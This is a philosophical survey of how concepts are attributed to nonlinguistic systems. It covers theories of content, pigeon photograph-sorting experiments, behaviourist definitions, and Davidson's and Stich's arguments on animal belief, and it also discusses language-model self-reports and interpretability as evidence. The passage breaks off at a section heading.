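# Attributing Concepts Without Language: Theories of Content, Animal Minds and AI Understanding

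## What it means to attribute a concept

A concept is a reusable component of thought that lets a thinker treat things as belonging to a kind or having a property. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can reuse either in other thoughts, such as that birds lay eggs or that bats fly. Psychologists use concepts to explain how people sort what they perceive, store what they learn and draw inferences from it. Scientists also attribute concepts to things that cannot tell anyone what they are thinking. They say that pigeons have a concept of a tree and, more recently, that language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) represent or understand concepts. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such claims have a clear meaning and, if they do, what evidence would support them.

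### Concept, content and extension

Attributing concepts is difficult partly because theorists disagree about what a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, internal items that stand for things somewhat as words do. Some philosophers instead identify concepts with abilities. On this view, having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. Others hold that concepts are abstract meanings that different thinkers can grasp. The choice affects what it means for a creature without language to have a concept. Someone who takes concepts to be representations will look for internal states of a particular kind, while someone who takes them to be abilities will ask what the creature can do.

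The content of a mental or internal state is what the state is about and how the state presents it. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of CAT is the set of all cats. Two concepts can have the same extension but differ in content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of ancient Babylonian astronomers, who had two concepts of Venus without realising that both referred to the same planet.

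A theory of content is an account of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. For example, it should explain why a certain thought is about blossoms forming and not the sun shining, pigs flying or nothing at all (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). One family of theories starts from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them.

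Any theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents something that is not the case. For example, a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street may take it for a cat. This is a mistake because the paper is outside the extension of CAT. If the concept applied to whatever triggered it, nobody could misapply it.

### A system that responds to dogs

Suppose a system, such as an animal that presses a lever or a program that prints a label, gives the same signal whenever a dog appears. An experimenter has recorded the signal for dogs of many breeds, in every kind of light, but never for chairs, cars, birds or fish. The system also gave the signal the few times a fox crossed the yard at dusk. The experimenter has not yet tried cats, sheep or foxes in full daylight.

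At least three contents fit this record: "dog", "furry four-legged thing" and "dog or fox at dusk".

| What appears | What the system does | If the content is "dog" | If it is "furry four-legged thing" | If it is "dog or fox at dusk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog, in any light | Signals | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A chair, car, bird or fish | Stays silent | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A fox at dusk | Signals | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
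| A cat in daylight | Unknown | A signal would be a mistake | Silence would be a mistake | A signal would be a mistake |

If the system stays silent in further trials with many cats and sheep in good light, the rival interpretation "furry four-legged thing" becomes hard to defend. But such trials can never separate "dog" from "dog or fox at dusk", because a dog detector that mistakes foxes for dogs at dusk gives the same signals as a flawless detector of dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk. The two interpretations differ only over whether the signal at the fox was a mistake, and the record of signals can't settle that.

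Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show why a theory of content should not simply choose the content that makes a system right most often. They consider a type of perceptual belief that is caused by dogs and also by foxes at a distance. If its content is "dog or fox at a distance", beliefs of that type are never false. Roche and Sober can accept that result for the occasional belief, but a theory that gave the same result for every belief would rule out error, which is common.

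The same problem comes up when the record consists of measurements taken inside a machine. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss an internal state of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. They point out that this is compatible with its being a state for "bridge" or for "famous landmark".

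### Three questions in one claim

To say that the system has a concept of a dog is to take a stand on three questions, which people often run together.

A theory of content tries to explain what fixes the content of a concept. On many theories the answer lies partly outside the thinker, in what natural selection or learning has shaped an internal state to do, or in that state's links with things in the world. On these theories, someone can be badly wrong about a thing and still be thinking about it. For example, a patient who believes that arthritis occurs in the muscles has a false belief about arthritis. For this reason the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the philosopher's question of what a concept refers to from the psychologist's question of what information people use when they sort things. If an experimenter found that a system sorts dogs by their ears and gait, that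 would answer the psychologist's question. It would still be unclear whether those cues serve to pick out dogs, or dogs and certain foxes.

A second question is what a system must be able to do to have any concept at all. Philosophers call such a requirement a possession condition and have not agreed on one. *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007) traces much of the dispute about animals to this lack of agreed criteria. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, find consensus only that the components of an ordinary adult's conscious thoughts, such as the thought that the left front tyre needs air, are concepts. The standards for other cases vary a good deal. Animal researchers often ask only whether responses generalise across a category. Many philosophers also require that concepts recombine freely, so that anyone who can think that the dog is hungry and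 that the cat is asleep can think that the dog is asleep. A system can sort things into categories without meeting this further requirement. English speakers, for example, hear "r" and "l" as belonging to different categories, but whatever does the sorting in their hearing need not be available for deliberate thought.

It also matters whether we are asking if an animal has our concept or any concept at all. A dog that has chased a cat up a tree presumably does not know that trees need water or that they burn, so perhaps it lacks the concept TREE that people have. Laurence and Margolis reply that the dog may still represent the tree in a way that suits a dog's life, with its own pattern of inferences, even if it does not know these facts.

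The remaining question is what evidence shows that a system meets the condition. Hampton (1997), in *Psychological representations of concepts*, explains why sorting alone is weak evidence. Water responds differently to temperatures above and below 0°C, but nobody supposes that it has the concept of its freezing point. Classification behaviour shows which categories a system imposes on its input but may show little about how it does so, and Chater and Heyes (1994) used this point to criticise talk of concepts in other species. A pigeon's sorting of photographs is therefore evidence, but a researcher needs a possession condition to conclude from it that the pigeon has a concept, and a theory of content to conclude that the concept is of a tree.

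### What language adds

Experimenters have extra resources when they study people. Hampton notes that we can instruct people on which basis to sort, ask them how they are doing it, and rely on the common assumption that their thought processes work like our own. In the dog example, an experimenter can ask a human observer to press a button for dogs, and then ask about the press at dusk. If the observer says "I thought it was a dog, but it was a fox", the reply is evidence, missing from the record, that the response to the fox was a mistake. It therefore favours "dog" over "dog or fox at dusk".

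People can often say whether they made a mistake without being able to spell out the concept they were using. Hampton asked people for the features that define everyday categories such as fruit, fish and furniture, and for most categories the features that all members shared did not separate members from non-members. In another study, his subjects agreed that a car seat is a kind of chair and that chairs are furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture.

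The attribution also depends heavily on the assumption that the observer is like the listener. The listener takes the observer's word "dog" to express the concept that guided the button press, because the listener's own words express the concepts that guide the listener's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* makes a related point about the argument from analogy, which infers that animals have minds from features they share with humans. Such an argument is only as strong as the likeness between the two cases, and humans are probably more like one another than like members of other species.

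### Why a fluent model still counts as nonlinguistic

A language model can answer every question that the experimenter would ask a person. If asked why it labelled the fox a dog, it may well reply that the light was poor and that it made a mistake. But that reply is testimony about the model's concepts only if the model uses "dog" and "mistake" to express concepts it has, and whether it has them is what the experimenter was trying to find out. In this sense a language model belongs with the nonlinguistic systems, because an investigator cannot simply take its sentences as reports of what it thinks. The investigator has to explain them in the same way as the rest of its behaviour.

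Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, states two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to serve as testimony. The statement must be about the model that produces it, and the state it reports must help produce it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the second condition, because today's weather did not help produce what the listener hears. Šekrst tested small, openly documented models about their own consciousness. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) used to train one family, Pythia. It occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the sample dialogues used to train another model, OLMo 2, as an assistant. The finished assistant denied being conscious in about 59% of its replies to a plain question, and in 92% when the prompt included a statement that it had no inner life. Šekrst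 concludes that such denials are no better evidence than affirmations would be.

These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and the fact that a form of words is learned does not rule out an inner state behind it. Human talk about feelings is also learned, as Šekrst acknowledges. Some self-reports by larger models do seem to depend on their internal states. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which frontier models detected concepts that a researcher had inserted into their internal activity, and other work in which a model detected that something had changed without identifying what. But a self-report can also be true without coming from introspection. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) observes, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to do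 so in training, not because it has inspected its own workings. To tell the two cases apart, investigators need an independent measure of the internal state. They therefore cannot start from a model's testimony, though they might eventually come to trust it.

None of this assumes that a model's words are meaningless, though some philosophers think they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that the speaker's intention decides which, and that a model's sentence has no literal meaning because the model has no such intentions. One reply, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model may inherit reference from the community whose text it learned from, much as people refer to the Andromeda galaxy without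 any perceptual contact with it. Even if that reply is right, the dog example still holds, because the printed word "dog" could refer to dogs, as the English word does, while the internal state that led to it had a different content or none.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Studying models alongside animals is useful in practice because researchers who study animal behaviour have long experience of tests that mislead. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe tests that underestimate an ability and tests that overestimate it. Dogs once appeared unable to keep track of a hidden object that an experimenter moved out of sight, but later work found that the container used to move it distracted them. Similarly, language models do badly at sums with large numbers partly because they receive digits in groups, and they improve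 greatly when researchers reduce that problem. An example of overestimation is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from his owner.

Animals and AI models still differ greatly. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that artificial agents, unlike most animals, can explain, persuade and apologise in human language. They therefore seem more like us than pigeons do, but the likeness is poor evidence because they learned to talk from text that people wrote. One argument for animal minds relies on the ancestors that animals share with humans, and it doesn't apply to models. The pigeon has also seen trees, while a model trained only on text has been given only descriptions of them, although many current models take in images too.

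Models are in one respect easier to study than animals. Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a model's internal operations to a degree they cannot match with a living brain. Better measurements provide much more evidence for applying a theory of content, but the theory is still needed, as the bridge example showed.

### Concepts, understanding and consciousness

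Having a concept takes less than understanding a subject. A small child can have a concept of dogs while knowing nothing of their ancestry or diseases. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual understanding from a grasp of particular facts and from a grasp of the principles that unify many facts. In conceptual understanding, a system connects varied appearances of one thing through a single internal representation. A model might connect spaniels, barking and the French word "chien" in this way and still reason badly about how dogs inherit coat colour. This distinction is not perfectly sharp. Some philosophers think that the inferences a thinker draws with a concept help to determine its content, and on their view a thinker who could infer nothing about dogs would not have the concept.

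Having a concept is a separate matter from being conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thoughts, but adds that they may turn out to occur in non-conscious processing too. Theories of content aim to explain how a state can be about something. They are not usually theories of how anyone grasps meanings or is conscious of them, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. It also seems possible to have a conscious experience of something without having the concept of it. Laurence and Margolis suggest that a dog looking at a mobile phone may have a visual experience much like a person's, though it is doubtful that any dog has the concept MOBILE PHONE.

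## Pigeons that sort photographs and the behaviourist account of concepts, 1950 to 1990

Much of the research on concepts in animals grew out of a definition that did not mention mental representations. In 1950 the American psychologists Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld proposed that an organism shows conceptual behaviour when it responds alike to members of one class of stimuli and differently to members of others. They called this "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes" (quoted in Wasserman, 2016, *Conceptualization in pigeons*). On this behaviourist account, "concept" is a name for acting in a certain way under certain conditions, not for a thing that an organism has.

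The account appealed to experimenters because it gave them something to measure. A child who says "puppy" when she sees a dog but not when she sees a cat meets the same condition as a pigeon that pecks at pictures of people and leaves other pictures alone. Neither has to explain the distinction in words. Psychologists outside the behaviourist tradition also used similar definitions. Epstein (1982) points out in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology* that Michael Posner considered a person to have formed a concept once they could give the same label or action to a series of different events.

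The original wording was too loose, because a pigeon that responds correctly to a dozen photographs of cars and a dozen of chairs may have memorised all 24. Wasserman therefore also requires that the animal respond correctly to new members of each class and be able to tell them from the old ones. Otherwise it might respond correctly to a new car only because it had not noticed that the picture was new.

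### Trees, water and one woman

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland, at Harvard, reported that pigeons could learn to peck at colour slides that showed people and not at slides that didn't. The birds also sorted slides they had never seen. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) extended the work to trees, water and one young woman, photographed from time to time over about a year.

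Eleven hungry pigeons took part, each in only one of the three experiments. In each session a bird saw 80 slides for an average of 30 seconds each, and about half of the slides contained the target. While a target slide was showing, pecking a lit key brought food at irregular intervals. Pecking during any other slide earned nothing and delayed the next slide. The experimenters used between 1,600 and 1,840 photographs for each target and made them as varied as they could. The trees appeared near and far, half hidden, and in all four New England seasons. The water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles, and many of the slides without water showed things that were shiny, smooth or blue.

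After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions with only new slides, 800 for each target. The experimenters counted pecks at a target slide only up to the first delivery of food, so that the birds could not use the food as a cue. They estimated the probability that a bird pecked faster at a target slide than at a slide without the target. A bird that could not tell them apart would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. Three of the four birds in the tree experiment had median scores of about 0.9. The average of the medians was 0.85 for trees and 0.79 each for water and the woman. The birds did clearly better than chance in 103 of the 108 recorded sessions.

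Some slides were near misses. At least three of the four birds in the tree experiment correctly rejected a stalk of celery and a vine climbing a cement wall. Most of the four birds trained on the woman rejected a picture of her husband wearing her scarf and another of a different woman in her apartment. But at least three of the four wrongly responded to a picture of her child, who sometimes appeared beside her in the rewarded slides. One would expect this kind of mistake if the birds had learned features that merely tended to accompany her.

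The experimenters also worried that a flicker of light or a sound from the equipment might be guiding the birds. To check, they made one set of new slides that they found easy and another that they found hard. Nine of the eleven pigeons fell to roughly chance level on the hard slides, and four did better than usual on the easy ones. The birds were evidently looking at the pictures, and much of what made a picture hard for people also made it hard for the pigeons. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that the birds' categories were at least correlated with ours, though perhaps imperfectly.

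Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable could find no set of visual features that all the tree slides shared. A tree slide might show nothing green, leafy or vertical, while a picture of celery could be both green and leafy. They compared this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which the members of a class share overlapping features but no single feature is common to them all. They also suggested that pigeons have an innate tendency to form roughly the same categories as people. This tendency would have to be quite general, because the pigeons also learned to recognise photographs of one particular woman, a category they could not have inherited.

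Pigeons in Wasserman's laboratory learned to sort photographs of cars and chairs as quickly and accurately as photographs of cats and flowers. Whatever is innate in this ability therefore does not seem to depend on the objects having mattered to the pigeons' ancestors.

### Memory for particular pictures

Those experiments used a harder task, in which the pigeon looked at a slide and then pecked one of four coloured keys, which stood for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. After training with ten slides of each kind, the birds chose correctly 81% of the time with the old slides and 64% with new ones, where guessing would have given 25%. So they had learned something they could apply to new pictures, but had also learned some of the old pictures individually.

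A later experiment varied the number of pictures per category while keeping the number of daily trials the same. Birds that saw one picture from each category reached the training target in 6 days but scored 27% on new pictures. With four pictures per category, training took 11 days and the score on new pictures rose to 45%. With twelve, training took 22 days and the score was 62%. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues propose in *Concept Learning in Animals* that scores rose because the more pictures a bird remembers, the more likely a new one is to resemble one of them.

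Memory for individual pictures can't fully explain how pigeons sort photographs, however. In another experiment, four pigeons spent 50 days sorting 2,000 photographs of people, flowers, cars and chairs, without ever seeing one twice. Their accuracy rose from chance to about 70% by the last ten days.

### How resemblance could do the sorting

In stimulus generalisation, a learned response extends to new stimuli because they resemble the trained ones. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a yellow light will also peck, more weakly, at an orange one. *Associative Concept Learning in Animals* describes this as a basic way for animals to respond appropriately to new events that resemble past ones. Zentall and colleagues think that generalisation and discrimination together largely account for how animals and people learn categories such as cats and chairs.

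It may seem that resemblance could not explain the tree experiment, given that the trees had no feature in common. A toy example shows that it could. Suppose that a pigeon registers only four features of a slide: leafy green, branching lines, brown patches and smooth surfaces. Each feature has a weight, which starts at zero, and the bird's tendency to peck is the sum of the weights of the features it sees. After each slide, the weight of every feature in it changes by

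0.2 × (outcome − sum of the weights present),

where the outcome is 1 if pecking brought food and 0 if it did not.

The first slide shows a leafy branch, and pecking brings food. The sum is 0 and the outcome is 1, so the weights for leafy green and branching lines each rise to 0.2. The next slide shows celery, which is leafy and smooth, and pecking brings nothing. The sum is 0.2 and the outcome is 0, so the weight for leafy green falls to 0.16 and the weight for smooth surfaces falls to −0.04. If the bird goes through the first six slides in the table many times, the weights settle at 0.5 for leafy green, branching lines and brown patches, and at −0.5 for smooth surfaces.

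| Slide | Features | Food in training | Tendency to peck afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leafy branch against the sky | Leafy green, branching lines | Yes | 1 |
| Bare tree in winter | Branching lines, brown patches | Yes | 1 |
| Trunk behind foliage | Leafy green, brown patches | Yes | 1 |
| Celery on a plate | Leafy green, smooth surfaces | No | 0 |
| Cracks in a plaster wall | Branching lines, smooth surfaces | No | 0 |
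| Brown sack on a tiled floor | Brown patches, smooth surfaces | No | 0 |
| New: whole tree in summer | Leafy green, branching lines, brown patches | Not in training | 1.5 |
| New: vine on a cement wall | Leafy green, branching lines, smooth surfaces | Not in training | 0.5 |

No feature occurs in all three of the tree slides used in training, and every feature in a tree slide also occurs in a slide without a tree. The model bird still sorts all six slides correctly, and it pecks hardest at a summer tree it has never seen. It is undecided about the vine, which most of the real pigeons rejected, so a realistic model would need more than four features, though it might not need very many. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) concluded from how pigeons sorted pictures of birds and mammals that pigeons probably reduce complex pictures to a few visual features or dimensions.

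Herrnstein and colleagues accepted that their results could be called stimulus generalisation, but thought that this explained little, because nobody had a satisfactory theory of generalisation or knew which physical dimensions the birds were generalising along. That objection is now much weaker. In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) tested a simple associative model on a series of category tasks that pigeons had mastered, some of which seemed to call for advanced cognition and attention. The model, which learns only by strengthening or weakening links between inputs and responses, closely matched the pigeons' behaviour. Successful sorting is therefore not, by itself, a reason to suppose that anything more elaborate is going on. The match does not prove that pigeons learn in this way, however, since a different mechanism might produce the same choices.

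Experimenters ran into the same difficulty with monkeys. D'Amato and van Sant (1988) trained cebus monkeys on slides with and without people, much as the Harvard group had trained its pigeons, and claimed to have evidence that the monkeys represented the concept of a person. But according to Allen and Hauser's *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), D'Amato and van Sant admitted that their experiments could not separate behaviour guided by a concept from stimulus generalisation. They doubted that similar experiments would help, partly because it was unclear what a concept was supposed to be. Allen and Hauser deny that the pigeon experiments show that pigeons have abstract concepts such as that of a tree.

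### Same and different

Resemblance between pictures should be less useful when the rule concerns a relation. A pair of red lights looks different from a pair of blue ones, but the lights within each pair are the same. Psychologists have used a task called matching to sample to test whether pigeons can learn this relation. The bird sees a colour on the middle of three keys and gets food for pecking the side key with the same colour. A bird trained with red and green might learn to choose whichever key matches, or it might learn two separate habits, one for red and one for green.

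Pigeons did reasonably well when experimenters replaced red and green with yellow and blue, which seemed to favour the general rule. But *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) points out that pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green, so their old habits would have worked nearly as well. In another experiment, pigeons trained with a circle and a cross also did well when moved to red and green, although the shapes do not resemble the colours. However, pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly even without earlier training, so their success may not have come from a rule.

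*Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021) regards a move from shapes to colours as more convincing evidence than a move between colours. It also notes that pigeons are wary of new things, so a bird that had learned the rule might still do badly at first with new stimuli.

Same-different tasks can also show which things look alike to an animal. In one experiment described by Zentall and colleagues, rhesus monkeys moved a lever one way if two successive pictures were identical and another way if they were not. The pictures showed human faces, monkey faces, trees, flowers and fruits. If two different fruits look more alike to a monkey than a fruit and a face do, it should mistake the two fruits for the same picture more often. The review cites this as one of several experiments suggesting that animals group pictures into such categories even without being rewarded for it. That supports Herrnstein's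 view that training may reveal groupings an animal already makes. An account based on resemblance would predict the same results, since the groupings may just be a matter of some pictures looking more alike than others.

### What the definition leaves open

A behaviourist can accept all this. If having a concept means responding in a certain pattern, it doesn't matter that the pattern comes from stimulus generalisation. The toy pigeon with four weights would then have a concept, or at least the beginnings of one, but the behaviourist would have trouble explaining what makes it a concept of a tree.

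The experiments measured how the birds responded to slides that the experimenters had chosen. Herrnstein and colleagues left out every photograph that contained a shrub or a bush, to avoid ambiguous cases. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether the birds' category was trees alone or trees and shrubs. The behaviourist account fixes the extension of the birds' concept only over the kinds of slide tested.

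Filling such gaps would still leave different contents that fit all the slides equally well. Pecking at any picture of a tree brought food, so a pigeon that thought "food here" and never thought about trees would have behaved in the same way. This is also true of the tests with new slides, because pecking at the trees continued to bring food. The birds might also have been sorting patterns of colour and shape without taking them for pictures of anything. Bovet and Vauclair (2000) observe that success in sorting slides does not prove that an animal understands what the slides represent. Dittrich, Adam and colleagues (2010) add that birds and mammals last shared an ancestor some 310 million years ago and that their visual systems have developed separately since, so we should not assume that a pigeon sees a photograph as we do.

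The behaviourist account has particular difficulty explaining mistakes. The tree pigeons scored about 0.85, so the slides they pecked at fastest were not exactly the slides with trees. If the birds' class is whatever they respond to alike, they never made a mistake. If it is the class the experimenters had in mind, some of the responses were mistakes, but only by the experimenters' standard. Nothing in the definition makes trees the pigeons' own standard. Correlational theories, which say that a state is about whatever it reliably covaries with, face a version of the same problem.

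The definition is also too broad. Hampton's freezing water responds alike within two classes of temperature and differently between them, even at temperatures it has never been at before. A central heating system, another of his examples, also sorts temperatures. A behaviourist can exclude both by requiring the organism to have learned its responses, as Wasserman's fuller version of the definition does. But a spam filter learns to sort messages, including new ones, and few people would say that it has a concept of fraud. Requiring a living organism would exclude the filter, but would not explain why only the pigeon's sorting deserves to be called a concept.

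### How far more tests can go

A behaviourist's best reply is that further transfer tests can narrow the possibilities. Experimenters can show the pigeons shrubs to find out whether the category includes them, or bare trees and green cars to find out whether the birds rely on green. They can stop rewarding pecks at trees, or reward some other response, and see whether the birds still treat trees as a group. They could also replace the slides with real trees. A researcher who ran many such tests would know far more about the pigeon's category than anyone knew in 1976, and could rule out many of the cruder alternatives.

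Each test, though, relies on an assumption about what the animal finds similar. Once researchers took into account how pigeons group colours, the switch from red and green to yellow and blue no longer looked like a fair test of a general rule. Experimenters can overcome this ordinary scientific difficulty by studying the pigeon's vision separately. But they are then explaining its responses partly by how it perceives things, and the behaviourist definition was supposed to use only the responses.

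As with the fox at dusk, no number of transfer tests can distinguish between two contents that agree on everything the experimenter can present. Nor can tests show which responses are mistakes. If a pigeon pecks at a convincing plastic tree, its category may include plastic trees, or the plastic tree may have fooled it. If it stops pecking once it has landed on one, that is some evidence that it was fooled, but it may instead have learned to distinguish two kinds of thing that it used to group together. To choose between these descriptions, we need some view about what the earlier pecks were meant to pick out.

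Keller and Schoenfeld could decline to choose between accounts of what the pigeon had in mind, because they used "concept" as a name for a pattern of behaviour. On their view, once we have described the pattern, there is no further fact about the pigeon's mind to settle. This position is consistent, but it makes the claim that pigeons have a concept of a tree much less interesting than it sounds. The claim would mean only that pigeons respond to pictures of trees in roughly the way described, so having the concept could not explain why they respond that way.

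## Attribution as interpretation: Davidson, Stich and Dennett, 1974 to 1987

Anyone who thinks that a pigeon has trees in mind, and does not merely respond to pictures of them, needs a way to get from what the bird does to what it thinks. Interpretationism provides one by holding that a system has the thoughts that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. The interpreter assumes that the creature is rational and asks which beliefs and desires would together make the most sense of everything it does, rather than matching single responses to single concepts. According to Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), interpretationists hold that the contents of this interpretation determine the contents of the creature's thoughts.

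The debate has mostly been about beliefs, but it bears on the concepts that make them up. If we cannot say what a dog believes, we will have trouble saying which concepts it has.

### The dog at the wrong tree

In 1972 the American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and runs on to the oak, where it rears up, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

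Davidson, in *Racionalne životinje*, a Bosnian translation of the 1982 essay "Rational Animals", asks what exactly the people at the window have attributed to the dog. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog also think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person could easily believe one of these things and not the other. With the dog, it is hard to know what the question means. Davidson's argument runs roughly as follows:

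1. A report of what someone believes can change from true to false if we swap one description of a thing for another description of the same thing.
2. Nothing a dog does settles which description of the oak belongs in the report.
3. It is therefore doubtful that the report attributes a belief to the dog.

Davidson also argues from the way beliefs depend on one another:

1. A belief is about a tree only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, most of them true, such as that trees grow and have leaves or needles.
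2. Without speech, we have no adequate grounds for crediting a dog with these general beliefs.
3. We therefore have no adequate grounds for saying that a dog has a belief about a tree.

The dog would not need any fixed list of beliefs, but if someone is wrong about nearly everything to do with a thing, we can no longer tell what they are wrong about. Davidson wrote in 1975 that "Too much mistake simply blurs the focus", in a passage that Starzak and Newen quote in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. His example was the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. If they had no idea that the earth is a large solid body circling a star, is it certain that they were thinking about the earth?

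In 1973, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong had already proposed an answer to the worry about descriptions. When we say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, we use our own words to pick out the things its belief is about, and we make no claim about how the dog thinks of them. Philosophers call this a *de re* attribution, as opposed to a *de dicto* one, which tries to capture the believer's own way of thinking. We often make *de re* attributions to people too. Starzak and Newen borrow the example of a boy who comes home crying from his first day at school, and whose mother explains that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Her explanation works even if the boy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican.

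Armstrong's answer seems right about what we ordinarily mean, but Davidson replies that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow, which it could not do without general beliefs about trees. His objection therefore depends largely on how many of these beliefs are needed. No two people have exactly the same beliefs about trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports that some philosophers reject Davidson's view because it seems to imply that two people could never have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson could reply that a large overlap is enough, but it is then unclear why a dog's smaller set of beliefs would not let it think about trees at all.

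Neither argument shows that thought requires language. Roskies points out that even if beliefs and sentences are both sensitive to how they describe a thing, it does not follow that beliefs need sentences, unless only language could have this feature. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, thinks that animals may have an internal language of thought without being able to speak or understand a public one. Davidson accepts that these considerations only suggest that thought requires language, and offers a further argument.

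### Surprise and the concept of belief

The main argument is short:

1. A creature with thoughts of any kind has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.
4. A creature with thoughts of any kind therefore has language.

Davidson argues that anyone with beliefs needs the concept of belief, because anyone with beliefs can be surprised and surprise requires that concept. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and then I empty the pocket and find no coin. I could stop believing the coin is there without being surprised. To be surprised, Davidson thinks, I must also notice that what I believed differs from what I have just found out, and so I must have a belief about my earlier belief.

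Anyone who has that concept also has the idea that a belief can be true or false whatever the believer thinks. Davidson suggests that we get this idea by communicating with others about a world we share. Someone fixed to one spot could tell an object's direction but not its distance, whereas someone free to move could work out the distance by taking bearings from two places. Similarly, two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other can each come to see the object as independent of them both. Davidson admits that he does not know how to prove that this is the only way to acquire the idea.

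According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers replies with a simpler explanation of surprise. A mechanism in the head could compare the contents "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket", detect the conflict, and then widen the eyes and heighten attention. This process doesn't need to represent that I believed anything.

Roskies argues that studies of children also count against Davidson's argument, which fails whether children acquire the full concept of belief early or late. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", but most developmental psychologists think that children do not understand until about four that another person can have a false belief. If so, young children have beliefs before they have the full concept of belief. Other researchers think that infants show this understanding in wordless tests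 before they can talk. If they are right, infants have the concept before they have language.

Davidson may have meant only that a believer must grasp that things can be different from how they seem. Roskies thinks that infants can do this too, and cites Karen Wynn's experiments with five-month-olds. Wynn put a toy behind a screen and then added another. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. This is weaker evidence than Roskies suggests, because a mechanism like the one Carruthers describes could make an infant stare even if it didn't grasp that it had been wrong. But this doesn't help Davidson much, because if such a mechanism is enough to explain surprise, then surprise gives us no reason to think that believers need the concept of belief.

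### Fido and the bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, begins with the case for saying that they do. Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and digs at that spot. The obvious explanation is that he wants the bone and believes it is there. If a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and goes there when he wants a beer, we explain his behaviour in the same way. People and dogs are related and behave alike in many ways, so it would be odd if beliefs and desires explained what the man does but not what Fido does.

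It is hard to say what Fido believes. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would show no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. A plastic bone coated in flavoured soya protein might fool him, and no one could explain to him how it differs from a real one. Stich thinks we would not credit a person so ignorant and so unable to learn with any beliefs about bones, and so we should not credit Fido with any.

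Armstrong had hoped that animal psychologists would eventually work out a dog's own concepts. Stich imagines that they have succeeded and can list exactly the shapes, textures and chemicals that make Fido treat something as a bone. We still could not use the list to report Fido's belief. "Fido believes that there is an object with such-and-such a geometry and chemistry in front of him" is even less plausible than "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him", because it credits him with concepts of geometry and chemistry. Stich argues that we can state the content of a belief only when the believer has a broad network of related beliefs much like our own, so knowing more about dogs would not solve the problem.

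Davidson requires a network of mostly true beliefs, while Stich requires one that the believer shares with us. Starzak and Newen think this difference is important. On Davidson's view, an animal whose network is too poor has no beliefs. Stich's argument leaves open the possibility that the animal has beliefs but we cannot say what they are.

Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, object that Stich sets the standard too high. A child who recognises the chicken bones on her plate surely has a concept of a bone, even if she doesn't know what bones are for. A doctor knows far more about bones than most patients do, but can still report that a patient believes she has broken one. Stich could reply that the child and the patient already share many other beliefs with us and could learn the rest, whereas Fido could not. That reply is fair, but it makes the question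 one of degree. Starzak and Newen argue that our reports of other people's beliefs are also only approximate, yet still explain behaviour.

### No content, or no content that we can put into words

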